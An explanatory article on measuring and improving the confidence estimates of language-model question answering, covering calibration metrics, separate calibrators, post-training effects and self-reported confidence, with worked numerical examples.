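# Estimating an AI model's confidence with a separate calibrator: when it beats the model's own probabilities, and how to evaluate the result

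## What a confidence estimate is and what a separate calibrator does

A confidence estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that an answer is correct. Question-answering systems built on large language models (programs trained to predict text) need these estimates because the models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The estimate can come from the answering model, which produced the answer, or from a calibrator, a second model that developers fit on earlier answers. Each of those earlier answers has a correctness label, a mark of right or wrong from a grader who has the reference answer.

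An answering model asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" might reply "1869". This is a candidate answer, since the system may still withhold it. Three numbers for it, invented for illustration, are 0.41, 0.88 and 0.70.

The 0.41 is the probability that the model would produce exactly this text in reply to this question. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives 0.41. The same answer in different words, such as "It opened in 1869", has its own probability, which is one reason 0.41 may be far from the chance that 1869 is right.

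The 0.88 is P(True), a measure from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022). The developer shows the model the question and the candidate answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True" or "yes". This is still the probability of a next word, so it also reflects the model's habits of speech. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a tendency to affirm any answer presented, which raises P(True) for right and wrong answers alike. The developer could also ask the model to write down a percentage, which gives another number. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.086 with signals taken from the models' behaviour and internal states. The phrase "the model's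 own confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says how it was measured.

The 0.70 comes from the calibrator. It means that about 70 in 100 of the past answers the calibrator grouped with this one were right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) writes the quantity as P(is correct | question, response), where the terms after the bar are the calibrator's inputs. A calibrator with other inputs would group the past answers differently and could give a different number without either number being wrong.

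The canal did open in 1869, but that doesn't show that 0.88 is the best of the three numbers. Checking confidence requires many answers, because a single correct answer is consistent with any probability above zero.

### Measuring confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right. Calibration differs from accuracy. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* entry compares two people. One picks between two options, always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. This person is perfectly calibrated but barely more accurate than a coin flip. The other claims 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time, making them far more accurate but less well calibrated.

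Discrimination is also a property of confidence estimates. It is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their numerical level. An example shows how the usual measures treat both properties. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives confidence 0.9 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.3 to the other five, two of them right.

Calibration error (ECE, for expected calibration error) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the expected distance between a confidence value and the actual chance of being right at that value. Since few answers share exactly the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins and compute

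$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, a common choice. In the example the answers at 0.9 were right 80% of the time and those at 0.3 were right 40% of the time. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

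AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

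The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and the example scores 0.21. The measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and can be split into a part for each.

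| Confidence given to the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five (four right), 0.3 to five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| The same, rescaled to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 to the six right, 0.95 to the four wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Rescaling passes a score through a fitted increasing curve. This corrects the level of the scores but keeps their ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change. The constant guess of 0.6 has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone. In the last row, the ranking is perfect but the confidence values are far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates both cases with two answers instead of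 ten and concludes that calibration and discrimination are logically independent. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the last row, it is 0.37 if all ten answers fall into one bin, but would be 0.39 with separate bins for 0.95 and 0.99.

Of the two people in the Alignment Forum entry, the overconfident one has the better Brier score, about 0.10 compared with 0.24 for the calibrated one (lower is better). The overconfident person was right more often, which outweighed overstating their confidence by nine percentage points.

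A confidence estimator can score well on every measure and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates questions whose difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, with the chance of a right answer equal to one minus the difficulty, and an estimator that reports that chance without looking at the answer. The estimator is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 5/6, about 0.83. But it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence, so it could not choose between two candidate answers. The paper calls such an estimator uninformative in practice, which is a little too strong, because it would do well at picking out the questions to pass to a human expert. In its 2022 paper, Anthropic trained models to produce this kind of estimate, called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone.

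### Thresholds, coverage and released errors

Most systems use confidence to decide whether to show an answer, releasing it only if its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions for which the system releases an answer. The released error rate (called selective risk in the literature) is the share of released answers that are wrong. In the first row of the table, a threshold of 0.5 releases five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and the released error rate is 20%. Releasing all ten answers would give 100% coverage and a 40% released error rate. The constant guess of 0.6 gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold releases either all of them or none.

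Discrimination determines which combinations of coverage and error a developer can achieve, and calibration lets the developer predict them. A developer who trusts the uncorrected 0.9 expects one in ten released answers to be wrong, but the actual rate is one in five, which is what the developer would expect after rescaling to 0.8. If the developer can tune the threshold on graded answers, it matters less whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. Raybaud, Langlois and Smaïli (2011), in *"This sentence is wrong." Detecting errors in machine-translated sentences*, observe that removing a constant bias from the probabilities has the same effect as moving the threshold.

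Raybaud and colleagues also show why the number of misjudged items is a poor guide. If a translation program gets 15% of its words wrong, a confidence measure that accepts every word misjudges 15% of them. A second measure that rejects every wrong word but also a fifth of the right ones misjudges 17%. The first measure has the lower error rate, but it doesn't help the user separate right words from wrong ones. The second has a coverage of 68%, meaning it accepts that share of the words, and all of them are correct.

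A more telling comparison sets the same limit on the error rate among released answers and measures coverage, the share of answers that each source of confidence allows to be released. Xiao and colleagues set the limit at 5% and tested a calibrator based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It gave 30% more coverage than the token probabilities of Llama3-70B, a much larger model.

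### How separate the calibrator is

Calibrators differ in how much information they use from the answering model. Xiao and colleagues define a "correctness model" as any system that gives a confidence for a question and response. This includes everything from a bare prompt to a second language model. The table covers the kinds that developers fit on correctness labels.

| Calibrator | Parameters | What it reads | Training data besides correctness labels |
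|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling curve | A few of its own | One score from the answering model | None, though the score reflects the answering model's training |
| Small classifier on internal states | Its own, on top of the frozen answering model | Numbers the answering model computes while it processes the text | None, though the states reflect the answering model's training |
| Fine-tuned copy or adapter | Those of the answering model, with changes | Question and answer, processed by the altered model | All that the answering model learned from |
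| Different model | None in common | The text of question and answer | Its own, which may overlap |

A rescaling curve can correct only the level of a score. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal states, can use more information. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had read the question but before it had written anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Because these probes run before any answer exists, they estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Other probes, such as the small neural network in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), also use the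 proposed answer.

That paper compared its probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra parameters that modify a model's internal computation while leaving the original weights in place. Letting the adapter change the internal features was important for good performance. However, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), models that generated text with such an adapter switched on made more cautious factual claims and expressed uncertainty more readily. The evidence is only a handful of examples, but an adapter that stays on while the model answers does alter the answers whose correctness it is meant to predict. To prevent this, the developer has to switch the adapter off while the model answers, or run a second copy of the model.

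A separate model that reads only text needs no access to the answering model's internals, which outsiders cannot see in most commercial models. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, which they call a "calibrator". They used DeBERTaV3, a comparatively small text-reading model, and trained it on about 12,000 questions and answers to predict the reliability of two answering models, one of them OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5.

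People often call a calibrator "independent" of the answering model, and the word can refer to parameters, information or training data. A calibrator can be independent in one of these respects but not another. A model from another company shares no parameters with the answering model and has no access to its internal states, but if both learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the second may well rate the first one's mistake as correct. A model can also be given different information when it judges its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers to a model either as its own or as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared to come from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared to come from the model. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference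 came from the conversation around the answer.

Xiao and colleagues trained their calibrator by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. The calibrator is therefore a fine-tuned copy of one of those models and separate from the other seven, although some of the seven come from the same developer and probably share part of its training data.

### Origins in speech recognition and translation

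Speech recognition researchers were using this idea in the 1990s, before today's language models. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) defined confidence in a recognised word as the probability that the word is correct given the available observations. They trained a small neural network on about 20,500 words from telephone conversations, using 13 features such as how well the sound matched and how many phones (speech sounds) the word had. The recogniser got 51% of the test words right. Always predicting the average accuracy gave a mean squared error (the Brier score) of 0.250, and the network reduced this to 0.185. They recommended reporting results relative to that constant prediction, which is still good advice.

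Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, brought the method to machine translation and gave reasons for using a separate layer. Statistical models produce probabilities, but these were often so poor that people treated them only as scores that rise with the true probability. A second model can learn to convert these scores into probabilities from the first model's results on new text. It can also use features that indicate how hard an input is but don't help choose the output, such as the number of unknown words in a sentence. It is usually small, so developers can refit it quickly for a new subject area. It only has to assess the few best outputs, which is easier than distributing probability correctly over every possible one. Gandrabur and Foster acknowledged some evidence from speech recognition that carefully scaling the original probabilities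 works at least as well.

Most of these reasons also apply to language models, but the calibrator is not always smaller than the model. For example, the 8-billion-parameter calibrator that Xiao and colleagues used is larger than the smallest model they applied it to.

Others soon extended the work. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, studied whole sentences as well as words, and tried several definitions of a "correct" translation because none is clearly right. Gandrabur, Foster and Lapalme (2006), in *Confidence estimation for NLP applications*, surveyed the method across language processing, with experiments in speech recognition, spoken language understanding and translation. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, already distinguished between measures based on the translation system's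 own output and "direct" measures, which use outside knowledge and so work even for a system that supplies no scores.

Gandrabur and Foster's 2003 results were mixed. They tested three translation models in a tool that suggests the next one to four words to a translator. With the threshold set so that 80% of correct suggestions passed, the weakest model's raw probabilities rejected 66% of wrong suggestions, and its calibrator rejected 77%. For the two better models the gain was about one percentage point, and a simpler calibrator without a hidden layer did worse than the raw probabilities. The largest gain in discrimination went to the model whose own probabilities were worst. The weakest model was right in 9% of its suggestions and the best in 22%, yet with calibrators the two had almost the same discrimination, 0.868 and 0.864 on a measure equivalent to AUROC. Calibrators also made the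 models comparable. Choosing between these two models' suggestions by the higher raw probability gave 17% accuracy, below the better model alone, while choosing by the higher calibrator confidence gave 24%.

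## Testing whether the model's own probabilities are good enough

Before building a calibrator, a developer should test the confidence estimates that the answering model already provides, since they take little or no extra work to get. The easiest to get is the probability of the text the model wrote. This probability depends on the answer's wording, as the Suez Canal example showed. It also measures how likely the model is to write a statement, which may differ from how likely the statement is to be true.

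### The probability of a text

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" with probability 0.30, "It's Paris" with probability 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15. These replies all give the same answer, so the model answers Paris with probability 0.70. But a developer who looks up the probability of a single reply would see at most 0.30. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed amount of probability, which lowers the score of a correct answer.

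Length has a similar effect. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of about 0.00004 whether or not its conclusion is right. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. This removes the penalty for length, but the mean can stay high when one important token is doubtful. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.30, the mean is 0.88.

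Neither problem arises when every possible answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Anthropic gave its models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the letters. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration worse.

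For open questions, the developer can estimate the model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes a method that groups answers with the same meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. A developer who can't see token probabilities can count the answers in each group instead. If 35 of 50 answers are Paris in some form, the estimate for Paris is 0.70.

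### An output layer that allows several right answers

The model's output layer makes different wordings compete for probability. At each position in the text, it uses a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities that sum to one across all possible tokens. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the German "Ich werde anfangen", which means "I will begin" or "I will start". If half the translations in the training data use each word, the training loss is lowest when "begin" and "start" both get a probability of 0.5. Both words are right, but the model looks unsure of either. Three such choices in one sentence would reduce the probability of a perfect translation to 0.125.

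Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer that only scores the text. It uses the same internal state as the original layer but applies a sigmoid function to each token separately, so several tokens can have probabilities near 1. The rest of the model stays frozen. They train the new layer to distinguish the token that comes next in the training text from ten other tokens. This training alone would count "start" as wrong whenever the text has "begin", so they never use a token as a wrong example if the original layer gives it a dominant share of the probability. Such a token is probably a valid alternative. In one comparison on DeltaLM, a translation model, this exclusion raised the correlation between the score and translation quality from 0.21 to 0.51.

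The new layer did less well on questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it cut the log loss (a scoring rule on which lower is better) of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from 9.4 to 1.7, which is still worse than the 0.69 or so from always guessing 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the new layer scored 0.64, only slightly better than that constant guess. The layer is easier to train because it needs no correctness labels, but it learns which words could plausibly come next, and a plausible word can still make a claim false.

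### Why a model trained to predict text can be calibrated

Grouping answers by meaning gives the probability that the model will answer Paris. This can be far from the probability that Paris is right, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. For base models, there is reason to expect some agreement between the two probabilities, because developers train these models only to predict text.

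The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the text that follows. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model assigns 70% to its main answer on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the confidence to 60% across the group would reduce the average loss for predicting whether the answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673. This change requires no new facts, so training should already have made it in a well-trained model.

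*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output can reduce its expected loss. A model can therefore be calibrated and still be far from the best possible predictor. The paper also proves that if smooth adjustments to the output can reduce the squared loss by no more than 0.01, a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.1.

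The argument fails if the model cannot make the adjustment. Logistic regression can fit only curves of a certain shape, and Błasiok and colleagues construct a simple case in which the best such curve is badly calibrated. The improvement must also carry over to new data. Developers trained earlier image classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly. This is very different from minimising the loss on new images, and these classifiers were poorly calibrated. Language models learn from so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

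### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole answers. To lower its probability of answering Paris from 70% to 60%, a model has to adjust the probabilities of its possible first tokens, such as "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do so only if its internal state already indicates how likely it is to answer Paris. The condition for calibration is therefore that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it can't identify the right one.

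Only part of this is proved. Nakkiran and colleagues show that calibration over meanings is equivalent to having no such improvement left to make, and that a small addition to the model could make the improvement if the model can estimate, at each point in the text, what its answer will be. The claim that base models find all the easy improvements is an assumption, supported mainly by experiments.

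For these they used models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models with post-trained ones, which have had further training on instructions, preferences or rewards. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models

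The prompts included five examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence and graded that group's answer.

Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. Model size made little difference to calibration. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were wrong more often, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

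Step-by-step reasoning made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. Reasoning is useful because it can lead to an answer that the model could not have predicted at the outset, but the condition for calibration fails in those cases. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

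Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. They trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from the question, the answers that the model would eventually give. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, models whose answers were easier to predict this way tended to have lower calibration error. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it comes from one model family and one dataset.

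The result covers only the most common answer, so a less common answer that appears in 20% of samples need not be right 20% of the time. The theory also assumes that questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where a common misconception may be the most likely continuation. Drawing 50 samples per question also takes a lot of compute.

### What post-training changes

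Most people use post-trained models, and training on rewards gives these models a different incentive. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first with a 70% chance of being right and the second with a 30% chance, and the model gets one point for a right answer. If it gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, it averages 0.58 points (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always gives the first answer, it averages 0.70. Training on rewards therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, while that answer's chance of being right stays at 70%.

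Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example replies, still with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than the third version. That version was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, using direct preference optimisation, and was significantly miscalibrated.

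Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as confidence. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They also gave more right answers at that level, so the share of these high-confidence answers that were wrong is more informative. The table gives this share for three of the pairs, calculated from the paper's counts.

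| Model | Version | ECE | Coverage at a threshold of 0.95 | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.02 | 6% | 3% |
| | Post-trained | 0.26 | 25% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.10 | 11% | 4% |
| | Post-trained | 0.38 | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 0.04 | 9% | 3% |
| | Post-trained | 0.40 | 31% | 26% |

The chat format explains only part of the change. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They also found that training on example replies already makes the token probabilities more extreme, which seems to conflict with the Mistral result. The results may differ because the two groups measured different things. A model that has learned one style of reply words its answers more predictably, which raises its token probabilities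 even if it gives each answer as often as before.

Rescaling can repair the model's probabilities if post-training changes only the level of confidence, but the evidence is divided on whether that is all it changes. Anthropic's 2022 paper found that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment, raising the temperature to 2.5 to flatten the token probabilities, largely fixed this on three sets of questions. The paper warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could undo. Huang and colleagues report that post-trained models also discriminate less well. They measured how widely sampled answers varied in meaning, and the AUROC of this measure fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely better than guessing. They drew the samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers less varied and may have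 hidden some of the remaining signal.

### Asking the model how confident it is

P(True) avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, because the model evaluates one fixed answer. In Anthropic's tests, it worked poorly without examples and tended to stay close to 50%. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved its calibration more than its discrimination. Discrimination improved on short questions when the prompt also included several of the model's own sampled answers, perhaps because the model could compare the answer with them.

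A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared this with other methods on post-trained models, estimating the models' probabilities by sampling where companies did not disclose them. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.07 for stated confidence, 0.14 for the share of samples that agreed and 0.16 for P(True). For GPT-4, it was 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.08 for the sample share. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often reduced the error further. On SciQ, a set of science questions, asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one reduced the ECE from 0.23 to 0.07. On TruthfulQA, even GPT-4's stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.35.

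Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and always claiming 25% confidence. A stricter baseline is to always state the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so this baseline would score 0.143, clearly worse than the 0.103 from its stated confidence. However, a quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can improve its score a lot by recognising these questions, even if it can't judge its answers to the rest.

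Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, while P(True) scored 0.96 and 0.92, respectively. Agreement with three more samples did much worse, at 0.79 for Claude and 0.77 for DeepSeek, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so small differences between these figures may be due to chance.

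Both self-reports were much weaker in other tests. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on questions about data tables and found that P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61. Gemini's was 0.51, although its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that on one set of science questions, a true-or-false check by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a Brier score of 0.36. This was better than the 0.43 from the average likelihood of its answers, but worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would score. Small models also tend to state the same confidence whatever they are asked. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

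No form of self-report is reliably the best, and a developer can't infer from one model or task which will work on another. The wording of the request also matters. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with differently worded but equivalent prompts, the reported confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers.

### Running the test

The developer needs a few hundred questions like those the system will face, along with the model's answers. The model should answer them with the same reasoning, chat format and sampling settings used in practice, because each can change calibration. After a grader marks the answers, someone should check the marks by hand, especially for confident answers marked wrong, because marking a correct answer wrong makes the model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic matching rejected four correct answers from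 DeepSeek and three from Claude out of 100.

The developer then computes each available score for the same answers: text probability, share of samples, P(True) and stated confidence. For each score, the developer records the ECE, AUROC and Brier score, and compares the Brier score with the one obtained by always guessing the model's average accuracy.

A few hundred answers are enough to detect large problems but not small ones. Sorting 300 answers into ten equal bins leaves 30 in each, and if the true accuracy in a bin is 70%, the observed accuracy will be off by about seven percentage points on average. Even a perfectly calibrated score could therefore easily have an ECE of 0.05. The difference between average confidence and overall accuracy is more stable, with a standard error below three points. When the model is usually right, the precision of the AUROC depends mostly on the number of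 wrong answers. At an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.03 if 90 of the 300 answers are wrong and 0.04 if only 30 are.

If both calibration and discrimination are good enough, the developer can use the score as it is. If the score ranks answers well but its values are too high or too low, the developer can correct it by rescaling. For example, DeepSeek's P(True) in the trivia test had an AUROC of 0.92, but it averaged 78% although 91% of the answers were right.

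Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. Before GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra tried 87 open conjectures in geometry, they asked it for the probability that it would resolve each one. These are forecasts of success rather than confidence in a given answer, but the same measures apply. The average forecast was 62%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures, or 10%, and its Brier score was 0.35. The AUROC was still 0.71, and the model resolved 24% of the conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 7% of the rest. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of similar forecasts would lower the Brier score to about 0.08. But a constant forecast of 10% would score 0.09, so nearly all of that gain comes from correcting the average. The model's ranking of the conjectures improves the Brier score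 only a little, though it would still help someone choose which ones to try first.

How much discrimination is enough depends on the use. A developer who can accept 5% of released answers being wrong should find the threshold that meets this limit on the graded answers and check the remaining coverage. If coverage is too low, rescaling won't help. The developer needs a score that uses more information, which might be another of the model's self-reports, a combination of several, or the output of a calibrator trained on correctness labels.

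## Working out whether a separate calibrator can do better

If the answering model's confidence already equals the true probability that each answer is correct, given everything a second model could use, no calibrator can improve on it. To see why, take a group of answers that look the same on all the available information, and let $q$ be the share of them that are right. An estimator that gives these answers a confidence of $p$ has an expected squared error of

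$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The $q(1-q)$ part is the same for every estimator, and the remaining part is zero only when $p=q$. If 70% of the answers are right, a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.21 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.25. Ranking answers by $q$ also gives the lowest error rate among released answers at every level of coverage.

The text of a factual question and its answer determines whether the answer is right. For example, Canberra either is or isn't the capital of Australia. A second model that could use that text and knew every fact would always give a confidence of 0 or 1. No answering model that makes mistakes reaches that standard, so in principle there is always room for improvement. The practical question is whether a calibrator that the developer can fit would capture any of it.

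Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, reach a similar conclusion about cascades, in which one classifier passes hard inputs to a second that takes more compute to run. They argue that if the first model's probabilities are accurate enough, a learned rule is unlikely to estimate them better without additional information, such as a fresh dataset. They also point out that the first model's confidence, even when accurate, is not enough to decide when to pass an input on. The best rule does so when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a penalty for the extra compute. If the first model has a 40% chance of being right and the second 35%, passing the input on makes a correct answer less likely, even though the first model's confidence is low. In their experiments with image classifiers, a learned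 rule beat the first model's confidence when the second model specialised in dogs, but gained little when both models had been trained on all the images.

A calibrator can do better than the answering model's confidence by correcting its general tendency to be too high or too low, or by using information that the confidence leaves out. The calibrator's form can also suit the task of judging answers, which is often easier than producing them.

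### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into parts that show how much each kind of improvement is worth. Let $c$ be the accuracy of the answers that share a particular confidence $p$, and let $\bar c$ be the accuracy of all answers. By the formula above, the answers at that confidence have an average squared error of $c(1-c)+(p-c)^2$. Averaged over all answers, $c(1-c)$ equals $\bar c(1-\bar c)$ minus the variance of $c$, so

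$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar c(1-\bar c)}_{\text{base rate}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,(c-\bar c)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\,(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration}}$$

where E is the average over all answers. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The base-rate term is the score from always stating the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and more of it lowers the score. The calibration term is a squared version of the ECE. A score beats the constant guess only if its resolution is larger than its calibration term.

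Suppose half the questions ask for capital cities and half ask for dates. The answering model is right 95% of the time on capitals and 35% of the time on dates, but it gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Overall accuracy is 65%, so the base-rate term is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275.

| Confidence | Resolution | Calibration term | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
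| 0.65 for every answer (rescaled) | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for capitals, 0.35 for dates | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.83 |

Rescaling removes all the calibration error, but no threshold on the rescaled confidence can separate answers about capitals from answers about dates. A calibrator that takes the topic as an input is also perfectly calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.9 on its confidence, the system releases only the answers about capitals. Coverage is then 50%, and 5% of the released answers are wrong, compared with 35% when the system releases everything.

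A strictly increasing curve can't change the resolution of any score. It changes the confidence value given to each group of answers, but not which answers are in the group or how accurate they are. It can therefore lower only the calibration term, which can't fall below zero. A curve with flat stretches merges groups of answers, which can only reduce resolution or leave it unchanged. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves more generally that no function of a score, increasing or not, has more resolution than the score itself under any strictly proper scoring rule.

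A curve that isn't always increasing can improve the ranking. If answers at 0.9 are right less often than answers at 0.7, swapping the two levels raises the AUROC without any new information. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers that may withhold a prediction. It separates the classifier's own errors from those caused by releasing the wrong predictions. Such a curve can reduce the second kind without changing the classifier.

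*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives temperature scaling as an example of a correction that keeps the ranking. This is exactly true with two options, but with more, changing the temperature can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one question's two options probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and on another question gives one option 0.55 and nine others 0.05 each. Halving the temperature raises the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.93, which reverses their order. Any resulting change in AUROC is a side effect, because the temperature is fitted to correct the overall level of confidence.

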